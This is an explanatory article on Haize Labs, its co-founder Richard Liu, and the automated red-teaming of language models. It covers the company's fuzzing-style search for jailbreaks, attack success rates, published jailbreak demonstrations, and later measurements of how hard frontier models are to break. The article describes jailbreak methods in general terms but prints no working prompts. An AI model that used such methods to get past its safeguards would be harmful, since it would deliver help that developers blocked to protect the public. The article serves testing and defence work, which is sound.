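# Richard Liu, Haize Labs and the automated testing of language models for jailbreaks

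## Who is Richard Liu, and what became of Haize Labs?

Richard Liu is one of the three founders of Haize Labs, a New York startup that tested artificial intelligence (AI) systems by using software to search for inputs that make them misbehave. His co-founders were Leonard Tang, the chief executive, and Steve Li. The company drew attention in 2024 by getting well-known chatbots to break their own rules, and its clients included OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company, announced that it had bought Haize Labs. Liu has made very little public under his own name. Tang usually spoke for the company, and nothing shows whether Liu agreed with him.

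### Basic terms

Haize Labs began by testing language models, the AI systems that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use training, filters and monitoring as safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as helping someone build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, but a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so finding one can give access to much of the help the developer tried to block. Jailbreak robustness is how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them.

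People look for jailbreaks for good reasons as well as bad ones. Haohan Wang and Haibo Jin design sophisticated jailbreaks and try them on models so that developers can strengthen the safeguards, according to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2025), where both work. This is a form of red-teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it fail. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term to military and cybersecurity practice. AI companies adopted it as chatbots spread to the public.

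People can red-team a model by hand, typing one prompt after another. Automated red-teaming uses software to search through far more inputs than a person could try. This can produce thousands of replies, and someone then has to decide which are harmful. A common solution is an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or classifies another model's output. Haize Labs worked on both the search and the judging. It called its automated search "haizing", and it later released Verdict, an open-source library for building judges.

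### What is known of Liu

It is reasonably certain that Liu graduated from Harvard, as Tang and Li did, and that he founded the company with them. Best of AI's *Haize Labs is using algorithms to jailbreak leading AI models* (2024), a summary of a VentureBeat article from 20 June 2024, gives both facts. AI Engineer's *Haize Labs*, a directory entry last checked against company sources in August 2026, also names the three men as founders. There is no record of what Liu studied, when he graduated or what he did day to day at the company.

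An early Haize Labs job advertisement, *Research Intern, Fundamental Safety Tooling for LLMs*, described the founders' backgrounds only as a group. The founding team wrote that they had turned down doctoral places at Stanford. They also mentioned a post as the first student researcher at the research institute Allen AI, and a machine-learning matchmaking service for more than 50,000 students. The team did not say which founder did what, so none of this can be attributed to Liu specifically.

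Liu probably owns the account "richard2" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. This is unproven, because the account gives only the display name "Richard", with no surname or employer. It lists one article, an introduction to the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard dated 23 February, and a "like" for the leaderboard itself. Haize Labs was behind that leaderboard, a 2024 ranking of models by how well they resisted attack, and one of the company's founders was called Richard. If the account is Liu's, he contributed to some of Haize Labs's earliest public work.

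Liu has no known interview, talk or essay on jailbreaks or robustness. Tang, Aidan Ewart and Brian Huang were the guests when the podcast The Cognitive Revolution covered Haize Labs' testing of OpenAI's o1 model in *Red Teaming o1 Part 1/2*. Tang also told Sherwood News that the founders had started the company because they felt that "you could not take the frontier labs at their face value" when those labs, which develop the most capable models, called their own models the best and safest. Tang said "we", so the remark may well describe Liu's motives, though it is Tang's account of them.

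### Founding, funding and clients

Sources disagree about when Haize Labs began. AI Engineer and Simplify's *Haize Labs*, a profile on a recruitment site, both give 2023. Dina (2026) reports in *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* that Tang dated the start to 2024. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr wrote in September 2024 that the company was seven months old, which would mean it began in about February 2024, the month of the leaderboard article. The dates could differ because founders often work together before they form a company. Haize Labs launched publicly in June 2024, and Best of AI records that Anthropic was already a client by then.

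The company's funding is less certain. About six months after starting, the founders wrote in their job advertisement that they had backing from the founders of several technology companies, including Hugging Face, Okta and Replit. 36Kr put this "angel" money, or early investment by individuals, at $1.05 million. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, later led a larger seed round, a startup's first substantial investment. Simplify dates the round to August 2024 and gives its size as $12.5 million. The trade publication DevCuration, in an article that Simplify reposts, traced the same figure to Haize Labs' own recruiting materials. A company blurb on the website PamPam rounds it up to $13 million.

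The seed round figure comes from the company, has been repeated consistently, and is probably about right. The valuation has weaker support. 36Kr reported in September 2024 that the new funding valued Haize Labs at $100 million, but two years later DevCuration found no primary source verifying any valuation. Even an accurate figure would show only what investors agreed to in one negotiation, not that the company had revenue to match, and Haize Labs never published its revenue.

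Evidence about clients is better, though much of it also comes from the company. In the job advertisement, Haize Labs named Anthropic, AI21 Labs (an Israeli model developer) and Scale AI (a supplier of training data) as users of its tools. In 2025 its website carried testimonials from employees of two of them. In one, Shanen Boettcher, chief AI policy officer at AI21, said that the testers had investigated different kinds of threat thoroughly and that their findings had improved the system (Haize Labs, 2025). The other came from Mrinank Sharma, who led work on adversarial robustness at Anthropic. Sherwood News reported that Haize Labs took part in the red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. By the time of the sale, the client list extended well beyond AI developers. *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability across its portfolio* (Scott, 2026) adds Air Canada, Deloitte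 and the games company Epic Games.

The company's products changed too, as it moved from testing other people's models towards making and running its own systems. In August 2024 it released Sphynx, a tool for catching "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. Two years later AI Engineer described Haize Labs as a builder of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The company still sold adversarial testing, but as part of a package that included simulated trials, supervision of agents at work and tools for collecting human feedback. On its recruitment page, it called itself "the AI that builds the AI".

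### The sale to Beacon

Beacon announced the purchase on 17 September 2026 and did not disclose the price. Nilam Ganenthiran, a former president of the grocery delivery company Instacart, founded Beacon at the start of 2024 to buy small software companies with unglamorous customers and improve their products with AI. One of these companies, Let's Camp in Saskatoon, makes the booking system for a riverside campground in British Columbia. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Beacon is building an AI empire by fixing Main Street's software* that Beacon had raised US$560 million and bought 45 companies by October 2026. In November, Nichols (2026) reported in *CPPIB takes $50-million USD stake in AI holding firm Beacon Software* that a Canadian pension investor had helped bring Beacon's latest round to $425 million.

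Haize Labs' staff became Beacon's Applied AI Research Group. Tang joined as vice president of AI research, and Dina reports that Li moved to Beacon too. The group's job is to build shared tools for testing and monitoring AI across all of Beacon's companies, which is awkward because failure means something different in each business. DevCuration compared two of them, noting that a campground reservation system that suggests the wrong site does much less damage than an election system that mishandles a ballot. Scott says Beacon valued Haize Labs' work with family restaurants and immigration law firms, which resemble Beacon's own customers more than OpenAI does.

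Liu does not appear in the coverage of the sale, and DevCuration found that the company's team page at the time listed only Tang and Li as co-founders. Liu most likely no longer had a leading role by September 2026, but these omissions do not establish when he left, or even that he did. Beacon gave few details about anyone's role except Tang's, and AI Engineer still named Liu as a founder a few weeks earlier, though a founder keeps that title after leaving.

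General Catalyst had invested in both companies. It led Haize Labs' reported seed round, and Beacon announced in June 2026 that General Catalyst and HarbourVest had led its $225 million round. Investors often help companies they own find one another, and a sale between two such companies can rescue a struggling startup or reward a thriving one. Without knowing the price or how the deal came about, outsiders cannot tell which this was.

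### What testing companies sell, and to whom

Companies in this business sell four main things. Red-teaming finds failures before a product is released. Evaluation measures how often the product does its task correctly and whether a fix has worked. Guardrails are filters that block bad inputs or outputs while a model is in use. Observability tools record what a deployed model does so that someone can notice when it goes wrong. A testing company has good reason to add guardrails and observability tools, because they bring in money for as long as the customer runs the system, whereas a red-teaming exercise may end with a report.

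Two groups buy this kind of testing. A handful of frontier labs want outsiders to attack new models before release, and being able to name them as customers helps a great deal in a sales pitch. The other group is far larger and includes banks, insurers, airlines and other businesses. They mostly want to know that an agent built on someone else's model will not embarrass them or lose them money. Haize Labs started with the labs and moved towards the businesses.

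Irregular has specialised in working for the labs and in the most serious kinds of misuse. According to Holmes, in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it to examine how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to Haize Labs because it sells both attacks and defences, but it also runs public contests with prizes for breaking models. Haize Labs focused more on automated search, and later on judging whether ordinary business tasks had gone well.

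Some of these companies are very small. Axios (2026) reported that General Analysis, which helps businesses deploy agents safely, raised $10 million in April 2026 and hoped to reach $2 million in revenue within 12 to 18 months. Larger companies have also been buying specialist companies. DevCuration compares the Haize Labs sale with Harvey's purchase of Guardrails AI, and Dina's article links to a report that OpenAI had acquired Promptfoo, another security company.

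Fortune (2025) reported that hackers from Def Con, a large annual security conference, dismissed red-teaming as "BS". In a report published with the University of Chicago, they argued that AI systems would stay dangerously vulnerable without a fundamental overhaul of security practice. The objection applies to any service that lists failures without addressing their causes. It applies less to a tester whose findings lead to changes in the system. Boettcher said this happened at AI21, but a testimonial that a company chooses for its own website is weak evidence of how often it happens.

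### Who pays the tester

A tester hired by a developer has a reason to be gentle, since the developer decides whether to hire it again. The developer also influences what the public learns. Red-teamers usually have to sign nondisclosure agreements that cover some details of the weaknesses they find, Sherwood News reports, while OpenAI publishes the names of the people and organisations involved. Readers can therefore learn that a respected company tested a model without learning how badly the model did. Haize Labs was in this position with GPT-4o, although Tang believes nobody should take AI labs at their word.

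Testers who work without a contract may also lose access to the model, because their tests rely on inputs that draw out undesirable output. Developers' usage policies generally forbid such inputs, and breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, as *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains. The paper proposes that developers promise not to punish research done in good faith.

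The opposite temptation is to exaggerate. A company that sells protection against jailbreaks benefits when customers believe that jailbreaks are easy, and an unknown startup benefits even more when newspapers print its examples. Haize Labs launched with demonstrations of that kind. This is no reason to think them fake, because anyone with access to the same version of the model can test whether a jailbreak works. Commercial interest could more easily influence which requests the company tries, how many attempts it allows, and what it counts as a harmful answer.

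Common standards would make either bias easier to catch. There were none in 2024, and Anthropic complained that this made it hard to compare models objectively, Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic also urged funding for outside red-teaming and clear rules tying the release of new models to the results. It was already buying such tests, so it had an interest in how those rules turned out. Without standards, a tester's need to protect its reputation still limits both biases to some extent, since it has little to sell if it never finds anything and will lose customers who can check its findings if it raises false alarms.

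Since Beacon's purchase, much of this work has had no outside client. Tang's group now tests products that its own employer wants to ship, so a bad result may delay a colleague's work, and Beacon has no obvious reason to publish it.

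## How does Haize Labs search for failures?

Haizing is a loop in which software sends messages to an AI system, scores the replies and uses the scores to choose the next messages. The aim is to find failures before customers do. The fullest public account is Tang's 2025 conference talk, *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era*. The organisers put the talk in the security track, but Tang told the audience that Haize Labs was closer to a quality-assurance company. Haizing combines fuzzing and property-based testing, which programmers already used on ordinary software.

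### Fuzzing and property-based testing

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it breaks. In *SoK*, a review of fuzzing research, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) credit a tool called AFL with popularising "lightweight coverage feedback". A fuzzer with this feature records which parts of the program each input reaches. It keeps the inputs that reach new parts and makes small changes to them to create the next round of inputs.

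Nobody can write down the right answers to a million generated inputs in advance, so the tester checks a general rule instead. The simplest rule, in TigerBeetle's *Random Fuzzy Thoughts* (2023), is that the program does not crash. Property-based testing uses more demanding rules. A classic example, from nelhage's *Property-Based Testing Is Fuzzing*, is that a sorting function should return the same numbers in order, whatever list it receives. Software generates lists and looks for one that breaks the rule. A rule can also compare two runs of a program. *Combining Property-based Testing and Fuzzing* (2019) describes a program that handles a secret, where changing only the secret should never change the public output.

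Language models are harder to test this way. Software can detect a crash or check exactly whether a list is in order, but deciding whether a reply is rude or amounts to a promise takes judgment. Haize Labs therefore replaces the exact check with a judge, often an LLM. The search also uses the judge's score, in place of coverage feedback, to decide which messages to pursue. This makes the whole method dependent on the judge, which makes mistakes.

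### The loop, step by step

Imagine a shop whose customer-service bot must never promise a refund, because only the staff can approve one. Haizing the bot would go like this:

1. The tester writes down the rule that the bot never promises a refund.
2. Software writes some customer messages, such as complaints about a late parcel or a broken kettle, and sends them to the bot.
3. The judge scores each reply. A polite refusal might get 10, a vague "I'm sure we can sort that out" might get 5, and a promise would get 0.
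4. The software writes new messages that resemble the ones with the lowest scores. If the kettle drew the vague reply, the next round has more complaints about broken goods.
5. The search stops when the bot breaks the rule or when the budget of tries runs out.

The shop then fixes whatever went wrong and runs the search again.

Haize Labs' customers began by listing "behaviors" to look for. For a customer chatbot, Haize Labs' *Choosing your behaviors* lists examples such as misquoting prices and allowing a full refund after the 30-day limit. According to Haize Labs' *Starting a red teaming run*, customers then chose a model, submitted the list and read the results on a dashboard. They could also choose fuzzing as a separate kind of test. Tang uses "fuzzing" to mean trying plausible variations on what ordinary customers write, and "adversarial testing" to mean imitating someone who is trying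 to break the system. A business with a customer chatbot needs both, since an honest customer with an unusual complaint could also get the bot to promise a refund.

Step 4 is difficult because there are so many possible messages. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to AI Engineer's *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era*, a write-up of Tang's talk. That allows about 10^51 sequences of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try them all.

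Tang treats this as an optimisation problem, in which the software looks for the message whose reply gets the lowest score. A tester with access to the model's internal workings can calculate which changes of wording should lower the score most. A tester who sees only the replies can try variations on promising messages and abandon the rest, much as a chess program explores moves. Testers can also search among numerical representations of meaning and turn the results back into text. Haize Labs wrote in *How does automated red teaming work?* that it developed its own algorithms and that they converged quickly, but it gave no details or measurements, so it is hard to tell how well it did any of this.

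The search can cover whole conversations as well as single messages, which matters because a bot may refuse a refund at first and give in several messages later. Tang said that when Haize Labs tested a large bank's debt-collection voice agents, it also added background noise and static and changed the frequencies in the audio.

### Brittleness and fixed test sets

Tang's main argument for haizing is that AI systems are brittle, meaning small changes in input can cause large changes in behaviour. The shop's bot might refuse when a customer asks "Can I have a refund?" but answer "Yes, within five days" to "Will I get my money back?", even though a person would see these as the same question.

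Tang also calls this "Lipschitz discontinuity", a term from mathematics. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is some fixed number K such that, for any two inputs x and y,

distance between f(x) and f(y) ≤ K × distance between x and y.

A small change in the input can then cause only a limited change in the output. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two sentences, so the term is an analogy here.

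Tang considers randomness a smaller problem than sensitivity to wording, though many people blame it for unreliable AI. A model can answer the same question differently each time, but developers can remove most of this variation by setting the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. That does not help when two customers word the same question differently. Tang is right, though the argument is weaker for products that run at higher temperatures, where both problems occur together.

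The public failures in the talk are weaker evidence. Tang mentioned false statements by Air Canada's support chatbot and a Chevrolet chatbot that offered a pickup truck for one dollar. These cases show that chatbots make embarrassing mistakes, but Tang did not show that a slightly different message would have produced a good reply. The bots could just as well have been wrong about the subject however people asked.

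Developers commonly test a system with a "golden dataset", a fixed list of questions with expert-approved answers, and compare the system's replies with those answers. If systems are brittle, this method has a serious gap. The shop's bot could answer every question on its list correctly and still fail on a rewording of one. Adding questions helps only with inputs similar to the ones added.

Fixed tests are still better for checking whether this month's version is better than last month's, because the questions stay the same. A search uses different questions each time, so a change in its results may come from the questions. OpenAI notes that mature programmes often use both evaluations and red-teaming. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, advises developers to keep successful attacks and run them again after later changes. The shop, for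 example, would add "Will I get my money back?" to its fixed list.

### Attack success rate and the number of tries

Testers usually report the results of adversarial searches as an attack success rate. For k tries per request, the formula is

attack success rate = (requests that obtained a harmful answer at least once in k tries) ÷ (requests tested).

If a tester tries 200 harmful requests up to ten times each and 30 of them succeed at least once, the rate is 15%.

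The number of tries can greatly change the result. If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all k tries fail is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^k.

| Tries per request | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

Two companies could therefore test the same model and accurately report success rates of 5% and 64%. Success rates, including those Haize Labs has reported for well-known models, mean little without the number of tries.

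Real tries are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. One reason is that some requests are much harder than others. If one request in 20 succeeds every time and the other 19 never do, the success rate is 5% after one try, as before, and still 5% after 20. Smaller differences in difficulty also pull the rate below the formula's figure. Retrying nearly the same message has a similar effect, because a model that refused the first version will probably refuse the second.

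Haizing tends to have the opposite effect because the software learns from its failures. Its twentieth message may be much more likely to succeed than its first, so the success rate could rise faster than in the table. Testers can reliably learn the rate at 20 tries only by making 20 tries.

### What a search can establish

A search can prove that a failure exists with a single example, however many other messages the bot handled properly. If the bot promises a refund, the shop can read the conversation, confirm that the judge was right and send the same message again.

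No search of this kind can prove that a system has no failures. If the search uses up its budget without finding one, a better search might still have found one, or the judge might have missed one. Strands Agents accurately describes this result as "evidence, not proof". Tang went too far when he told the audience that such a result means a system is "essentially ready for production".

Random testing at least lets the shop estimate how common failures are. If the shop picked 300 real customer messages at random and none led to a promise, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such messages would, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Even then, a bot that answers 100,000 messages a month might make hundreds of promises. Haizing does not support this calculation, because the software chooses messages that are likely to cause trouble, so the shop cannot use a count of 50 failures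 to estimate how often real customers will run into one.

A report of a clean result is most useful when it gives the effort spent and the standard for success. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters that block jailbreaks, does this well. It reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. An attack could still have succeeded on some of the eight.

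Human testers remain important. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) describes an experiment in which up to three experts independently attempted each jailbreak through an ordinary chat window, within a fixed time limit. They got past existing safeguards through long conversations, which few automated attacks covered at the time. Up to two other people and a language model checked each success. In October 2024, Haize Labs introduced Cascade, its own automated method for long conversations.

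People are also better at noticing problems that nobody has listed, but they are slow. Tang said the debt-collection bank estimated that Haize Labs' search took five minutes, while the bank's staff had needed about three months. Nobody has shown that the two searches tested the same things, so the exact ratio means little, but software can send messages much faster than people can. In a testimonial for Haize Labs, Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne praised the speed and variety of the prompts and described the product as a tool for human researchers.

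### From finding failures to preventing them

Tang's best example of testing that led to fixes is a loan calculator that Hungary's largest bank was preparing for its customers. The bank had written an 18-line code of conduct for it. Haize Labs found many jailbreaks, along with situations that the rules did not cover. Tang said that the bank fixed these problems and was then able to release the product. The rules were apparently incomplete as well as poorly enforced, so the bank would have had to revise them too.

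Haize Labs wrote about such repairs from the start. In a March 2024 blog post, it discussed what a developer should do with a set of attacks that work. According to the post, the standard approach at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta is to train the model to resist them. A business that rents its model from one of these companies has much less control over training, so it needs protection around the model too.

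One option is to use filters, and Haize Labs observed in February 2024 that simple, lightweight classifiers could stop most of the contrived attacks in recent research. It was much less impressed by ready-made filters. Its January post, "Content Moderation APIs are Really, Really Bad", discussed OpenAI's free moderation service. These views are compatible because a filter can work well against attacks that look strange and still miss harmful text that looks normal. In September 2024, Haize Labs also recommended access controls for models that search company documents, so that users can't obtain files they have no right to see. Access controls limit the damage when other safeguards fail. For example, if the shop's bot cannot issue refunds, it can still embarrass the shop with a false promise, but it can't pay out any money.

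The company sold its own filters, called detectors. Customers could describe unwanted content in plain language, choose a ready-made category or search for exact patterns of text, according to Haize Labs' *Creating a detector*. The detectors checked both inputs and outputs, and customers could adjust them to the weak points that red-teaming had found, according to Haize Labs' *Detectors*. A detector for refund promises would help the shop because it could block a bad reply however the prompt was worded. If it were too strict, though, it would also block a truthful message that the staff had approved a refund.

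Cost matters too, since a filter has to check every message. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) reports that by January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were using "probes", which take little compute and look for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. The probes check everything first, and only suspicious cases need the checks that take more compute. Constant filtering therefore costs far less than it did when Haize Labs gave its early advice.

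By May 2025 haizing was one of four products on the company's website. Judge scored outputs, Monitor tracked systems in use, and Robustify was for improving them. By August 2026 the company was selling a package for agents called the "Reliability Harness", which also had guardrails that ran while an agent worked. Guardrails are a sensible addition because searching before release will always miss some failures. But once Haize Labs began building agents, it was also testing its own work. AI Engineer notes that its projects included comparing agents with human experts on data the agents had not seen. That comparison is a better safeguard against flattering results than another search by the same company, as long as the customer chooses the experts and the data.

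## Did Haize Labs show that frontier models are easy to jailbreak?

Haize Labs showed in 2024 that it could jailbreak many well-known models. It published little about how much work this took, and it did not show that the answers would have helped anyone do serious harm. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though people often treat them as a single finding. One transcript can prove that a jailbreak exists. To show that jailbreaks are easy to find, a tester also has to count the failed attempts. To show that they help an attacker, the tester has to compare the answers with what the attacker could get elsewhere, such as from a search engine or a weaker model.

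### The 2024 demonstrations

The company's public case began with the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard, which it released with Hugging Face in February 2024. Haize Labs wrote on its blog that many attacks in recent research were "extremely contrived" and unlikely to come up in real use, so it wanted to rank models using more realistic ones. The blog's summary includes no model names, sample sizes or success rates. A ranking by itself would not show whether the models are easy to jailbreak, because one would come first even if they all were.

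The launch in June 2024 reached far more people. Haize Labs posted a video saying it was a bad day to be a language model, and Best of AI reports that the company had already jailbroken dozens of models, including audio, image and video generators. The company also posted examples on the code-sharing site GitHub. Starlog's *Get Haized*, a review of that collection, describes a fake exposé of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, a short password-cracking script and violent images. The collection did not identify the models that had produced the text and code, or include the attacks' success rates.

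Outsiders could not check these examples without the model versions, and without a count of attempts they could not tell whether the Altman passage took one message or ten thousand. The examples were decent evidence that jailbreaks existed across many kinds of AI system, but they did not show how much effort the jailbreaks took.

Haize Labs gave a fuller account of its work on o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Tang and two colleagues told The Cognitive Revolution in September 2024 that they had tested the model for about a month. They ran automated attacks using a large, fixed set of harmful requests on topics such as fraud, misinformation, sexual content and illegal activity. They left advanced biology and chemistry to testers with expertise in those fields. A nondisclosure agreement prevented them from describing their methods, and they gave no sample size or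 success rate. They did not know how OpenAI had used their results, so they could not say whether their work had made o1 safer.

The interviewer asked how an amateur would fare against current models. One of Tang's colleagues said it would be "fairly difficult" but not impossible. Tang thought amateurs still had a good chance, and said that jailbreakers on Twitter often got pretty far after five or ten minutes of thought. One of them had posted a jailbreak of o1 within hours of getting access. Both answers could be right, since people who jailbreak models as a hobby are much better at it than most. The team was more cautious in the interview than in its launch video. One member pointed out that making a jailbreak ten times harder, and the jailbroken model ten times less useful, would be worthwhile even if some attacks still worked.

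In October 2024, Huang, Maximilian Li and Tang reported in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* that they had got Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, to give harmful answers to 86.3% of 320 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They allowed up to 20 tries per request. A language model flagged harmful answers, and humans then checked the flagged ones.

### Did publishing jailbreaks do harm?

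Starlog objects that Haize Labs published working jailbreaks without fixes, which could help people with bad intentions while doing little for defenders. Tang answered this kind of criticism in a VentureBeat interview, summarised in Global Village Space's *Haize Labs*, saying that the company went on the offensive to provide defences and that the provocative examples were meant to show why preventing harmful outputs mattered. Haize Labs also invited the public to suggest jailbreaks, but Tang said it would refuse requests involving child sexual abuse material or revenge porn.

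The published outputs were not very dangerous. Anyone could write a nasty paragraph about Sam Altman without a jailbreak, and simple password-cracking scripts were already easy to find. The wording of the attacks was a bigger risk, because a reader could try it on a more harmful request. Refusing to work on certain subjects does not remove that risk.

Tang's argument that offence serves defence is strongest when testers report to developers privately. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, then worked with both companies to reduce them, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). When FAR.AI later published a comparison of several companies' models, it gave the developers the full version first and removed details that might enable misuse from the public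 one, so readers could learn which models were weak without learning how to attack them. Haize Labs could have redacted its examples in the same way, though its launch video would have been much less striking.

### How much work a jailbreak takes now

Jailbreaks still exist. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said that a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had broken every model it had tested. Developers do not claim otherwise. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that perfect resistance is probably not currently possible for any company. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 the same month, with its strongest safeguards so far. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard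 to find, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and use monitoring to catch any that got through.

Jailbreaking frontier models generally takes much more effort than it did in 2024. *aiXamine* (2026) compares older and newer models on the same jailbreak tests, scoring their resistance out of 100. GPT-4o scored 51 and GPT-5 scored 90, while Claude 3.5 scored 71 and Claude 4.5 scored 98. The improvement was even larger against an attack that adapts to the model's replies, where GPT-4o scored 5 and GPT-5 scored 75. These figures probably overstate the newer models' resistance somewhat, because that attack dates from 2023 and developers have had years to prepare for it. Progress was also uneven, as Google's Gemini 3 scored only 20 against the same attack.

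Davies measured progress by how long the team took to find a universal jailbreak, which was about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Davies called this a rough measure, and the ten-minute result relied on a public attack the team already knew. Still, seven hours is a long time for specialists who do this every day, and an amateur would presumably need longer.

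How hard a model is to jailbreak depends on the subject. Davies described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. Companies had put most of their effort into preventing a few severe dangers. Haize Labs' 2024 examples mostly concerned defamation, violence and other ordinary misuse, so they are poor evidence of how well a model protects information about biological weapons.

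Davies also argued that the improvement came more from this investment than from models getting smarter. In data from a public jailbreaking contest, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance. If that is right, developers cannot expect the problem to disappear as models get smarter, and a company that spends little on safeguards can release a very capable model that is easy to jailbreak.

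FAR.AI found this in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half the requests stated a harmful purpose, and the other half asked for technical information with little legitimate use. The team built 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques. It chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The team tried every attack on a few requests in each subject and kept the promising ones for larger tests. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

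| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were plainly cheap to jailbreak. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so a beginner could not get the same result just by spending $58. But many of the techniques were public, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that a person could find some of them in about fifteen minutes with a simple web search. FAR.AI's automated scoring probably did not inflate the results much. In a check against human labels, it wrongly counted about 2% of failed attacks as successes and missed about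 24% of successful ones.

Even the weak models resisted jailbreaks in some subjects. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5, even with expert help, but it could find one for cyberattacks for about $24. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, could evidently build strong safeguards for a subject when it tried. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, suggested in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that developers had started with biology and that good safeguards take about a year to build.

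The zeros for Claude and GPT should be read with more caution. None of 1,000 random attacks succeeded, so probably fewer than about 0.3% of the possible combinations would work. But FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands could still work. FAR.AI had also helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix earlier models, so both companies may be better prepared for its attacks than for other people's.

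More importantly for Haize Labs, FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Haizing's central search loop works this way, although some of Haize Labs' other attacks do not. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because of their cost, and acknowledged that they can be especially effective against the strongest models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), another automated test, supports this. It covered 7,826 harmful requests and found that both models resisted most attacks. Most of the successful attacks were adaptive, while fixed tricks for disguising a request had almost stopped working. A company like Haize Labs would therefore probably still find failures in the strongest models, though nobody has published a haizing result for Fable 5.

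People have also attacked Fable 5 by hand. Anthropic's public contest before launch drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but participants found two that worked on particular, fairly simple tasks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch and that Anthropic disputed it. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models. Gleave doubted for most of a decade that anyone could solve this problem, but now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs long, detailed help from a model.

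Attackers can choose their target, however. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so strong safeguards at two companies do not protect the public from weak ones elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are even easier to jailbreak. Gleave said FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 models did score 99 on *aiXamine*'s jailbreak tests, higher than Claude 4.5, but those tests only involve sending the model messages. Someone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards entirely.

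### Does a jailbreak help someone do harm?

A dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows why a jailbreak's existence is weak evidence that it is dangerous. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

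Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and said the researchers had mostly asked Fable to fix insecure code, a normal part of defending software. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended", a remark Simon Willison quotes in a blog post. Moussouris received the report from Anthropic but said the company was not paying her.

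The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The bypass apparently gave attackers almost nothing new, yet because of it users lost access for over two weeks and then got a more restrictive model.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to rate jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Raters would consider how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Haize Labs' password-cracking script would score very low for added capability, though the jailbreak's wording would score high for ease of discovery because the company had put it online.

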